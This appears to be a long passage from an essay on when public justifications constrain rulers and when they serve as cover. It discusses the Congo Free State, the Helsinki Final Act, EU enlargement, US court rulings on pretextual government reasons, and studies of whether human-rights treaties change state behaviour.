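People who learn too late that they must explain themselves become defensive, as Tetlock argued in 1985. Even under good conditions, accountability mainly corrects mistakes that come from too little thought, and it can make other mistakes worse. For example, people may give weight to irrelevant information because it seems safer to consider everything.

The finding about timing suggests an addition to Elster's theory. A minister who expects to be questioned while she is still choosing which hospitals to close may drop the closures she could not defend, which is the effect Mill hoped for. If she has already signed the order, she will respond to the same questions by looking for studies that show the hospitals were inefficient, and by the time she has found some she may believe them.

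### From students to rulers

Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums, and rulers may not behave like them. The debaters are the closest match, since many politicians once competed in debates. Schwardmann and colleagues mention Boris Johnson and Michael Gove, both former presidents of the Oxford Union. More experienced and successful debaters changed their factual beliefs less than the others did, but became just as overconfident in their case. A political career might therefore make someone less prone to believe convenient statistics, but no more doubtful about his cause.

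People may be less generous outside a laboratory than in one. In dictator games, people typically give away more than a quarter of the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment at a bus stop in Las Vegas where a man in a hurry handed strangers $20 in casino chips and said they could split it with another man standing nearby. Every stranger kept all the money. Laboratory participants may be fairer partly because they know a researcher is studying them and so have an audience even when the game is meant to be anonymous.

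Larger stakes probably make self-deception more attractive as well. A student who admits that she cheated on a coin flip loses a little self-respect, while a president who admits that his emergency was a pretext may lose his office or go to prison. He also has supporters who will tell him that the emergency was real, and the people who could contradict him may be afraid to.

One difference between these experiments and politics does favour Elster. The debaters prepared for 15 minutes and the essay writers wrote for five, whereas a politician may repeat the same principle for 20 years in front of people who believe it. Pascal's advice, which Elster borrowed, was about long habit, and none of the experiments lasted long enough to test it. Years of repetition might change what people want as well as what they think is true.

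But years of repetition also give a ruler time to adjust the principle. A ruler who defends emergency powers as a way to protect democracy will have to decide many times whether to give them up, and each time he can conclude that democracy still needs protecting. In Rustichini and Villeval's experiment, players lowered their idea of a fair gift after a single round.

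## When have rulers and states been held to their own justifications?

A ruler who lowers his standards in private still has to deal with what he said in public, which is harder to revise once it is written into a treaty or constitution. In each of the four cases below, people took a standard that governments or officials had adopted largely for their own benefit and used it against them. Something changed in every case, though probably never because of the words alone, and in the first case only after a very large number of people had died.

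### Leopold II and the Berlin Act

In 1876 Leopold II, king of the Belgians, invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and told them that bringing civilisation to central Africa was a crusade worthy of their century. The next year he wrote to his ambassador in London that he did not want to miss his chance at a slice of "this magnificent African cake". Belgium's politicians had little interest in a colony, and bigger powers had claims nearby, so Leopold presented his venture as a charitable association that would fight the slave trade and keep the Congo open to merchants of every nation.

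This got King Leopold II what he wanted. Around the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the major powers recognised his association's claim to a territory more than 70 times the size of Belgium, which he then ruled personally as the Congo Free State. His association also accepted the conference's General Act, which guaranteed free trade in the Congo basin, prohibited trading monopolies, and bound every government there to protect the "native tribes" and improve their moral and material well-being.

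Leopold soon broke these promises. He claimed for the state all land that Africans were not visibly living on or farming, along with its ivory and rubber. When world demand for rubber rose in the 1890s, his officials and the companies he licensed gave villages rubber quotas. They held women hostage until the men brought in enough, and soldiers killed people in villages that resisted. Officers often demanded a severed hand for each cartridge a soldier used, as proof that he had not wasted it on hunting.

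Nobody took a proper census before the 1920s, so the death toll is uncertain. Historians' estimates of the fall in population range from about one million to more than ten million. Soldiers killed some people, but hunger and disease probably killed many more, and the birth rate also fell.

George Washington Williams, a Black American historian, was among the first to use Leopold's promises against him. In 1890 he travelled up the Congo River and published an open letter to the king that compared those promises with what he had seen. Leopold's allies attacked his character, Williams died the next year, and no government acted on his complaint.

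E. D. Morel had more success a decade later. As a clerk for the Liverpool shipping firm that carried the Congo's cargo, he noticed that ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory but went back with little except guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. Morel became a full-time campaigner, and in May 1903 the House of Commons passed a resolution in which it noted that the Congo state had guaranteed humane government and no monopolies, and asked the British government to consult the other signatories of the Berlin Act. The government also sent its consul, Roger Casement, into the interior. His report, which Britain published in early 1904, described hostage-taking, mutilation and deserted villages.

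The Berlin Act gave Britain grounds to complain that it would otherwise have lacked, since governments at the time generally treated a ruler's conduct towards his own subjects as his own business. Because the Act also banned monopolies, Liverpool merchants who cared more about access to the rubber than about the people collecting it joined the complaint.

To answer Casement, Leopold had to act as if he had nothing to hide. In 1904 he appointed three judges to investigate, probably expecting them to clear him, since a commission he had set up in 1896 to protect Africans had achieved almost nothing. The judges heard hundreds of witnesses and confirmed most of what Casement had reported. Belgian politicians had dismissed the British critics as jealous traders, but they could not say that about the king's own commission. Parliament approved annexation in 1908, and Belgium took over the colony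 on 15 November, along with the Free State's debts. It also promised Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. Forced labour continued in milder forms, and Britain did not recognise the annexation until 1913.

Belgium might have annexed the Congo anyway. Leopold had left it to the country in his will in 1889, and a loan agreement the next year gave Belgium an option to take it over after ten years. Missionaries' photographs of mutilated children probably moved more people than any treaty article.

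France had signed the same Act, and companies in its colony across the river copied Leopold's system, including the taking of hostages. The French government sent the explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza to investigate in 1905 and then suppressed the report. Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France the year before and did not want to reopen them. No great power needed Leopold's friendship, so he had no comparable protection.

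### Soviet dissidents and the law on paper

Stalin's government adopted a constitution in 1936, shortly before the worst of the Great Terror, and advertised it as the most democratic in the world. It promised open trials and freedom of speech and assembly, though it granted these freedoms only in line with the interests of the working people. The promises barely constrained the government, because no Soviet court would enforce them against the Communist Party.

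In September 1965 the police arrested the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, who had published satirical fiction abroad under false names. The mathematician Alexander Esenin-Volpin suggested that protesters demand only that the state obey its own law. On 5 December, Constitution Day, a few dozen people gathered in Pushkin Square in Moscow with banners asking for an open trial and respect for the Soviet constitution. The police broke up the meeting within minutes and detained about 20 protesters.

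The writers gained little from this. Their trial was open in name, but only people with passes could attend. The court sentenced Sinyavsky to seven years in a labour camp and Daniel to five. Later in 1966 the government added new offences to the criminal code that made similar protests easier to prosecute. But other dissidents adopted Volpin's method because it forced officials to arrest people for quoting Soviet law, which looked worse than arresting them for opposing the state.

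The Soviet government made its second set of promises to a foreign audience. It wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and largely got this in the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975. In return it accepted a principle committing every signatory to respect human rights. According to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, this worried some members of the Politburo. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured them that they would still be masters in their own house. Soviet newspapers then printed the Act in full.

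In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow that collected evidence of violations of the Helsinki Final Act and tried to send it to the other signatories. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and the Charter 77 movement in Czechoslovakia used the same approach. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance. The signatories had also agreed to hold review conferences, where Western diplomats could raise the cases of individual prisoners.

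The Soviet government arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By September 1982 so few of the Moscow group's members were still free that they disbanded it. An observer that autumn could reasonably have concluded that the Final Act had helped the police find their opponents.

Mikhail Gorbachev's government released Orlov in 1986 and most other political prisoners over the next few years. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the Final Act contributed importantly to these releases and to the fall of Communism in Europe. On his account, Communist governments accepted the human-rights principle because they wanted legitimacy, and this gave dissidents a shared text to organise around. The dissidents' evidence then persuaded Western governments, several of which had not cared much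 about the principle in 1975, to make better relations depend on it. At the review conference in Vienna from 1986 to 1989, Western delegations would not agree to a final document without releases and freer emigration.

Other scholars emphasise other causes. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute the Soviet retreat from the Cold War mainly to economic decline and the cost of competing with richer countries. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), the historian Stephen Kotkin argues that organised opposition was tiny almost everywhere except Poland, and that the Communist establishments collapsed because they were in debt and no longer believed in themselves.

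The timing favours these critics. The Final Act had the same wording when the police arrested Orlov as when Gorbachev released him, but by 1986 the Soviet Union had a new leader who badly wanted Western cooperation. Economic weakness explains why Gorbachev wanted the West's goodwill, but not why Western governments asked for a physicist's release as well as cuts in missiles. Thomas makes a good case that Helsinki determined part of what the West demanded, but it is much harder to show that Communist governments would have survived without the agreement.

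### The European Union's promise to the East

Western European governments had said since the 1950s that they were building a community for the whole continent, and their founding treaty allowed any European state to apply. While Communist governments ruled the eastern half, no country there could accept the invitation, so Western leaders could look generous by repeating it without having to act on it. When Communist rule began to collapse in 1989, they faced the prospect that they might have to honor it.

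In *The Community Trap* (2001), the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig examined why the European Union kept the promise anyway. Of the twelve members in the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to admit the new democracies. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland expected to lose subsidies to poorer newcomers, and some estimates suggested that the budget would have to grow by a fifth to two thirds under existing rules. France feared that the new members would side with Germany. The supporters had interests too, since Germany would gain trade and stable neighbours, and Britain's Conservative government apparently hoped that enlargement would loosen the union.

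The applicants had little to bargain with. Most of them did between 40 and 65 per cent of their trade with the EU, while they accounted for at most about 5 per cent of its members' external trade. The first result, the association agreements that the EU began signing in December 1991, reflected this imbalance. They opened the EU's market to many industrial goods but protected farming, textiles, coal and steel, where the applicants could compete. During the negotiations, Portugal blocked further concessions on textiles, and France did the same on beef. The agreements described membership as the applicants' goal but did not say that the EU shared it.

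The applicants and their supporters then pointed out that this was inconsistent with what Western leaders had been saying. Hungarians noted that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons, despite the economic difficulties. Margaret Thatcher said in 1990 that Europeans could not call these countries part of Europe and then say the club was too exclusive to admit them. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, mocked politicians who made speeches "with a sob" in their voices on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

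Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment: people are pressured into acting against their interests because refusing would contradict their own earlier arguments. It happened in small steps. President François Mitterrand of France disliked enlargement, but according to his adviser Hubert Védrine he felt morally awkward about resisting it. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that supported their hopes of joining. Hungary's prime minister promptly said in public that he trusted Mitterrand's word, which made it more embarrassing to break. The Commission also added a favourable sentence about membership to the draft association agreements without authorisation, and no government formally objected.

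In June 1993 EU leaders agreed in Copenhagen that the associated countries "shall become members" if they met certain conditions. Negotiations with the first five began in March 1998. Eight formerly Communist countries joined in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007.

Opponents of enlargement looked for a respectable reason to resist it, and their best argument was that the EU had to strengthen its institutions before it grew. This argument was awkward for Britain, which wanted weaker institutions, but not for Germany, which had always asked for both stronger institutions and a larger EU. Opponents also could not easily call Václav Havel or Lech Wałęsa undemocratic. When Belgium, France and Italy declared in 1997 that institutional reform had to come first, they took care to deny that they were trying to block anyone from joining.

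A dispute about which applicants the EU should negotiate with first also illustrates Elster's impartial equivalent. Denmark and Sweden wanted the Baltic states included, while Italy favoured Bulgaria and Romania, but all three argued that negotiating with only some applicants would divide Europe again. A principle that suited Denmark's interest in the Baltic therefore also helped Bulgaria, and in December 1999 the EU agreed to negotiate with the five countries it had left out. The Kosovo war earlier that year, which made instability in the Balkans look more dangerous, probably also helped persuade it.

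Members who could no longer openly oppose enlargement fought over its terms instead. At first, farmers in the new member states received only a quarter of the direct payments that EU rules gave western farmers, and existing members could restrict workers from most of the new states for up to seven years. The principle therefore settled whether these countries would join, but self-interest strongly influenced the terms.

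Schimmelfennig admits that he has no direct evidence that the reluctant governments were moved by concern for their credibility. His main evidence is that they stopped objecting, but they may have stopped because membership was years away and they could still veto it. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argued in 2003 that enlargement served the existing members' long-term interests at a modest cost, and that the applicants accepted poor terms because they needed the deal more. If Moravcsik and Vachudova are right, the reluctant governments were not giving up much. Entrapment still explains well why politicians with real objections would not state them, but it is less clear that the EU would have stayed closed if they had.

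### When opponents have no reply

Almost any accusation of inconsistency has an answer, so entrapment should be rare unless something rules those answers out. Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson proposed an explanation in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007) that does not depend on anyone's motives. They imagine a claimant and an opponent arguing before an audience. The opponent can reject the claimant's description of the issue, or accept it but deny that the conclusion follows. He loses if the audience would accept neither reply, even if he has not changed his mind.

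One example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men the state has conscripted since the 1950s. Druze leaders argued that people who perform the same military service deserve the same rights. Jewish politicians had long linked citizenship to service, so they could not easily reject that link, and they could not deny that the Druze served. Governments accepted the claim to equality, although Druze towns have often complained that too little money followed.

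This theory helps to explain why the same tactic succeeded in Brussels and failed in Moscow in 1965. An unanswerable argument puts pressure on people only if they are obliged to answer it. Soviet officials had no good reply to a protester who held up a banner asking them to respect their constitution, but they could arrest the protester instead of replying.

It also matters whether the opponent shares the audience's standards. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, Volodymyr Zelenskyy used the same tactic when Ukraine applied to join the EU five days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022. Most leaders found it hard to refuse, but Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed the application openly and seemed to enjoy being the exception. In December 2023 he left the room while the other leaders agreed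 to open negotiations. The Commission had released about €10 billion of frozen funds to Hungary the day before, and he may well have stepped aside because of the money rather than embarrassment.

### Reasons in court

Judges can oblige officials to answer, and they are also bound by the reasons they give. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), points out that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever it is. If he says he gives to one charity because it feeds starving children, a friend who supports a similar charity can fairly ask him to donate to it or explain how the two differ.

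Courts commit themselves in the same way. When the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives in 1965, it relied on a right to privacy, and lawyers could then use that right in cases unrelated to contraception. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people reasonably rely on it. The commitment can be overridden, but a lawyer who wants to avoid a court's earlier reasoning has to explain why it does not apply.

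Schauer also describes how courts avoid being bound by their own reasons. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not enforce agreements against selling homes to Black buyers, reasoning that a court that enforces private discrimination makes it an act of the state. Taken literally, that reasoning would have covered every discriminatory will and every racially motivated complaint of trespass, but the Court never applied it that widely. Judges who foresee this problem give a narrower reason or, often, none. The Supreme Court turns away thousands of cases a year without explanation.

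Under a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts may uphold a government agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when making it. Lawyers cannot save the decision later with a better argument, which leaves less room for the after-the-fact justifications that Tetlock described.

But the agency may make the same decision again for different reasons. In *Chenery*, the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers profit from shares they bought during its reorganisation. After losing, it reached the same result on new grounds, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The rule can still change the outcome if the government runs out of time. In 2020 the Court blocked Donald Trump's first administration from ending a programme that protected about 700,000 immigrants brought to the country as children. It refused to consider reasons that officials had added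 nine months after the decision. Trump left office before his administration could lawfully end the programme.

### The census question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the information to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Many states and cities sued because the Census Bureau's own experts expected the question to discourage immigrant households from responding. Places with many immigrants could then lose seats in Congress and federal money.

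The lawsuit uncovered documents showing that Ross had wanted the question since early 2017, long before the Justice Department asked for it. His staff had looked for a department willing to make the request, and the Justice Department made it only after Ross had spoken to the attorney general.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Ross's explanation was contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the judges could not ignore "the disconnect between the decision made and the explanation given". Quoting an earlier judge, he added that they were "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

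The stated reason had made Ross's position worse, because Roberts also held that the law allowed a citizenship question and that Ross could reasonably have chosen to ask one. An honest explanation might have survived. Ross could not simply invent another reason, because the government had told the courts that it had to start printing the forms within days. After some hesitation, the administration left the question off the 2020 census.

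The deadline could therefore be an alternative explanation for the result. The evidence was also unusually good, since courts rarely let people who sue the government search its internal emails for motives. A year earlier, the same Court had accepted a national-security justification for Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, even though he had called during his campaign for keeping Muslims out.

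### Doubtful reasons in 2025 and 2026

Courts normally presume that the government's stated reasons are its real ones, and anyone who says otherwise needs substantial evidence, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. Lawyers call this the presumption of regularity. During Trump's second term, many judges stopped making this assumption.

By November 2025, *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), published by the legal journal Just Security, listed more than 60 cases in which courts distrusted what the government told them. In some, judges found that the official reason was a pretext, for example when the administration froze Harvard's research funding or withheld food assistance during a government shutdown. By March 2026, Just Security's total had reached 90 cases. Many of these were early rulings that a higher court could reverse, and The Nation (2026)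 complained that month that the Supreme Court was still giving the government the benefit of the doubt.

The US president may dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of the governors, because of allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook sued, and the government argued that courts had no power to review the president's reason. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court left her in office for the time being because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to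 justify dismissal.

Roberts repeated his remark about naiveté and warned that without limits any alleged misstep could become a "ready pretext". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* reads this as allowing judges to examine a president's real motives, but concedes that the Court may only have meant to set a high standard for what counts as cause. Adrian Vermeule, a conservative law professor who disliked the ruling, also thought it endorsed looking for pretexts. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had hoped the census decision would be "a ticket good for this day and this train only", dissented again.

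On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Cook could challenge Trump's reason because the law required him to have one, but trade commissioners can no longer bring that kind of challenge, however bad the president's motive. A government that loses arguments about its justifications can therefore try to remove the duty to give them.

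Judges also depend on officials to obey them. Just Security's November 2025 study listed 26 cases in which courts found or suspected that the government was not complying with their orders.

### E. P. Thompson on why rulers accept legal limits

In *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), the historian E. P. Thompson offered an explanation of why a ruling class would tolerate courts that sometimes decide against it. The book is about the Black Act of 1723, which Parliament passed under Bolingbroke's opponent, Robert Walpole. The Act made dozens of offences punishable by death, including hunting deer in disguise and cutting down young trees. Thompson, a Marxist, had no doubt that it served rich landowners against people who had long used the forests.

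Thompson rejected the view of some fellow Marxists that law was merely a disguise for class power. He argued that law can make power look legitimate only if people believe the law is fair, and they will stop believing this if judges always find for the powerful. The law therefore has to follow its own rules and, "on occasion", seem fair "by actually being just". England's rulers had justified themselves by the rule of law for so long that they sometimes had to accept verdicts they hated. Thompson called the rule of law an unqualified human good, which dismayed many on the left. The legal historian Morton Horwitz replied that it also helps the rich and clever exploit legal forms, and makes inequality look like equality.

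Thompson's argument does not establish how often the law has to be just. "On occasion" might mean one case in three or one in a thousand, and a shrewd government would want to lose only as often as it had to. Parliament did not repeal most of the Black Act until 1823, so the rule of law gave the Act's victims no quick relief. The argument also applies only to rulers who want their subjects to see them as legitimate. It fits eighteenth-century England, which had no modern police force and a small army at home, much better than it fits a government that can rule by force.

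### What the successful cases had in common

Leopold, the Soviet leaders, the EU's members and Wilbur Ross had all put on record a standard or reason that others could quote. Precise wording helped critics hold them to it. Morel could test the Berlin Act's ban on monopolies against shipping records, whereas Leopold could always say he was working on his subjects' moral well-being.

Someone also had to invoke the standard, often at considerable risk. Orlov spent nine years in prisons, camps and exile for doing so. Critics with something to gain were easier to dismiss, so Leopold's defenders talked about Liverpool's merchants and Britain's own colonial record. Leopold's judges and Havel were harder to dismiss because they had no such interest.

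The cases differ most in who could impose consequences for a breach, and this seems to explain their outcomes better than the quality of the arguments does. Williams and Morel both appealed to Leopold's promises, but only Morel had a government's support. The dissidents of 1965 could appeal only to the state they were criticising, while those of the late 1980s had the support of Western governments whose cooperation Gorbachev wanted. Ross faced a court that could stop him. In each successful case, those who imposed the consequences were outside the speaker's control and had something he needed, such as recognition, trade or a lawful order to print the forms.

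Foreign governments could also be very slow. Belgium annexed the Congo 23 years after the Berlin Act, and Orlov went free 11 years after the Helsinki agreement, whereas the census case took 15 months. Courts are faster partly because a judge has to rule on a complaint that a foreign government can ignore indefinitely.

All four cases are famous because something changed, so they cannot show how often public justifications restrain anyone. A fair count would track every promise from the time it was made, including those of the French government that suppressed the Brazza report. Statistical studies of human-rights treaties come closer, because they include the governments that signed and carried on as before.

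## When does a justification serve as cover rather than constraint?

Governments that torture people have been about as likely to ratify treaties against torture as governments that don't. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, found this in data on 182 states from 1976 to 2003, after allowing for differences in wealth, population, region and type of government. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, argue that ratification gives repressive governments an easy way to display commitment to norms they have no will or capacity to follow. Some of these governments may nonetheless have hoped to reform.

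If that is right, fine words can do the opposite of what Elster expected. They satisfy the people who might otherwise have demanded action.

### Talk in place of action

The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson worked out the general form of this argument in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986). He argued that when the people whose support an organisation needs want incompatible things, it can satisfy some of them with talk, others with decisions, and others with what it produces. When this arrangement lasts, it is organized hypocrisy, in which the institution's talk satisfies one demand while its conduct follows another.

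An organisation can deceive without anyone planning it. It can set up departments that believe different things, so that each outside group finds someone sympathetic to talk to. It can show concern by discussing an insoluble problem at length. It can also adopt an elaborate procedure for weighing every alternative, which looks responsible but tends to leave people less committed to carrying out any of them. Brunsson thought these inconsistencies were useful, because a consistent organisation would have to disappoint somebody whose support it needed.

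In an invented example, a port's governing council needs 10 points of goodwill from residents who want cleaner air. Each million it spends on cleaner equipment earns 1 point, and publishing a clean-air strategy earns 6. Publishing the strategy therefore reduces the spending it needs from 10 million to 4 million, and a more impressive strategy that earned 9 points would reduce it to 1 million. Each point the strategy earns lets the council spend a million less on cleaner equipment.

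This works only because residents reward the council for publishing the strategy. If they withheld approval until the air was cleaner, publishing would gain the council nothing, and it would still have to spend 10 million to earn that approval. If they also punished broken promises, a council that did not intend to act would do better to publish nothing. Elster and Brunsson therefore disagree mostly about audiences. Elster assumes that an audience remembers what a speaker said and holds him to it, while Brunsson assumes that it gives him credit in advance and turns to something else.

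### Sovereignty and its exceptions

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty* (1999), drew on Brunsson's ideas to explain relations between states. He used the term organized hypocrisy to mean "the presence of longstanding norms that are frequently violated". For example, strong states have long interfered in the affairs of weak ones, although states have long affirmed that no outside power may interfere in another state's internal affairs.

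At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, for example, the European powers made recognition of Romania's independence depend on equal rights for people of every religion, a condition that mainly concerned its Jews. The powers were interfering in Romania's affairs while insisting on their own independence. Romania amended its constitution the next year, but most Jews could still become citizens only through individual acts of parliament. Over the following decades parliament naturalised only a small fraction of them. Germany had held out for a settlement between Romania and German investors in its railways, and the powers recognised Romania once that settlement was reached.

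Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes doing what one's role requires from doing what gets results. He thinks rulers mostly want to stay in power, so they do what gets results when the two conflict. No authority above them can settle which principle applies, and each side usually has a respectable one to cite. At the Congress of Berlin, for example, the powers could cite religious equality and Romania could cite its independence.

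Krasner claims that talk and conduct are merely disconnected, so a promise should make no difference to what a government does. Brunsson makes the stronger claim that talk compensates for conduct, so a promise should make conduct worse by relieving the pressure to improve. Elster's theory predicts that a promise improves conduct at least somewhat. Human-rights treaties can be used to compare these predictions, because each government ratifies on a known date and outsiders have scored its conduct every year since the 1970s.

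### The paradox of empty promises

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) unsettled many international lawyers by reporting that ratification sometimes coincided with worse conduct. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) examined 153 states from 1976 to 1999. It counted how many of six United Nations treaties each state had ratified and scored the state's repression on a five-level scale, from rare political imprisonment and torture to state terror that reaches the whole population.

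States that had ratified more treaties were more repressive, even after the researchers allowed for past repression, democracy, wealth, trade and population. They estimated that an average autocracy, with average links to international campaigning and civic organisations, had a 28 per cent chance of being at the middle level, widespread repression, if it had ratified none of the treaties. The chance was 42 per cent if it had ratified all six. For an average democracy, the chance rose from 18 per cent to 30 per cent.

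Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that ratifying human rights treaties can shield a government from pressure. Ratification makes the government look legitimate, so other governments find it harder to press for further change, and the treaty bodies cannot punish violators. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995.

They also found that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive. For an autocracy that had ratified nothing, going from no such links to strong ones lowered the estimated chance of widespread repression from 32 per cent to 24. They call the combination a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify treaties they don't intend to keep, but ratifying helps make human rights a standard that nobody can openly reject, and campaigners then use that standard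 against those governments.

This evidence for the shield is weaker than it first appears. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui say they cannot tell whether a treaty encourages repression or merely fails to stop a government that was already getting worse. Brunsson's argument depends on foreign pressure falling after ratification, which they did not measure. When they allowed for differences between years, the estimated harm from ratification fell by half and was no longer statistically significant.

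Their 2007 study found that states that were repressive when they ratified the Convention against Torture or the main treaty on civil and political rights behaved neither clearly better nor clearly worse a year later. The most violent governments had about an even chance of showing some improvement, whether or not they had ratified. These results fit Krasner's account better than Brunsson's, but they don't rule out a real effect. The one-year estimate for the torture convention is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 40 per cent in the odds of a worse score to a rise of more than 50 per cent.

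### More favourable results

Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), argues that averages across all countries hide the places where treaties work. She expects the largest effects in countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies. People in a stable democracy already have most of the rights in question, and demanding them in a stable autocracy is too dangerous. In the countries in between, lawyers and campaigners can use a treaty in court or in parliament with some chance of winning.

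She found fairer trials and less torture in such countries, among other improvements. But according to *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a later study of child health, she found that ratifying that convention had only a weak benefit for measles vaccination and none for vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

Emily Hencken Ritter, who wrote *Contentious Compliance* (2019) with Courtenay Conrad, thinks treaties are most effective against the most repressive governments (Entman 2019, *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed*). This is nearly the opposite of what Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded. She objects that other scholars look at repression alone. Governments mostly repress people in response to dissent, and a treaty may also make people more willing to protest. A government could then respond to each protest with more restraint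 while facing more protests.

The disagreement persists partly because nobody can assign treaties to governments at random. A government that ratifies may already be planning reforms, or may be facing criticism because its conduct is getting worse. In either case, ratification would correlate with a change in conduct that the treaty did not cause. Researchers correct for this in different ways and get different answers.

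### Were the monitors getting stricter?

The scores may also be misleading. Researchers derive them from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, and Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that the people who write these reports now look harder for abuses, look in more places, and count more kinds of treatment as abuse than they used to. Suppose a police force tortures 1,000 people a year and monitors hear about 100 of them. Twenty years later it tortures 500, but monitors hear about 150. The reports would then show a 50% increase in torture even though it had halved.

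Christopher Fariss built a statistical model that lets the standard change from year to year. It compares the annual scores with records of mass killings, which he thinks are less sensitive to how hard anyone is looking. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), he estimates that respect for human rights has improved since about 1980 and that ratification is associated with better conduct instead of worse.

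Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked whether the State Department wrote more about torture in a country after it ratified the torture convention. They drew 15 countries at random, 14 of which had ratified, and compared the coverage three years before ratification, in the year of ratification and three years after. They saw no systematic increase, but in their published word counts, the passage on torture was longer three years after ratification than three years before in 11 of the 14 countries. This supports Fariss's suspicion that later governments faced closer scrutiny, though it doesn't show that ratification caused the extra attention, since the reports may have been getting longer everywhere. A stricter standard for every country would also help explain why the apparent harm from treaties shrank when the researchers allowed for differences between years.

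In 2018 the political scientists David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replaced Fariss's data on torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, and his model still produced the same improvement. The trend came almost entirely from the decline in mass killing. When they let all the indicators count more equally, the improvement disappeared. Fariss has defended his method, but it would be rash to conclude from it that governments now torture less. His work does make it hard to believe that treaties worsen conduct, because that finding depends on scores that may have become harsher as more governments ratified.

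### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a review of 224 quantitative studies of treaties, with a statistical analysis of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable benefit overall. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade reduced child labour, though it was not written to protect children.

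Outside trade and finance, the only feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade agreements have an advantage because breaking one usually costs another country money, which gives that country its own reason to retaliate. Few people abroad lose anything by ignoring a government that tortures its own citizens.

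The review cannot show how large a treaty's effect was, because it converted very different results into a common measure of statistical strength, which indicates only how confident one can be that there was some effect. It also has the problems of the studies it combined, probably including the scores that Fariss criticises. Still, its result on enforcement fits the historical cases, where change came when someone the speaker did not control could withhold something he needed.

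### How a good reason protects the speaker

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023), in *Justifying Dissent*, studied what an audience thinks when it hears a respectable reason, which treaty statistics can't show. They asked liberal American social media users to read a Washington Post article in which a criminologist argued that more police officers on the street mean less violent crime. Participants could then join a campaign against the movement to "defund the police", though other liberals might take their opposition as a sign of racial prejudice. Those who joined decided whether to post a tweet supporting the campaign.

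Half of the participants could tweet that they had seen the article before joining the campaign, and the other half that they had seen it afterwards. Everyone saw the article twice, so both versions were true, and both linked to it. Only the first let readers suppose that the article had changed the writer's mind, and people given that version were 11 percentage points more likely to post. The timing made no difference in two similar experiments with less stigmatized causes, so the excuse seems to have mattered only when people had something to fear.

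Readers also treated writers more leniently when they had an excuse. Bursztyn and colleagues showed the tweets to other people and let them deny the writer a $1 bonus. About 40 per cent denied it when the writer had an excuse, compared with 47 per cent when the writer had none. Readers were also more likely to guess that a writer with an excuse had approved a donation to a pro-Black organisation.

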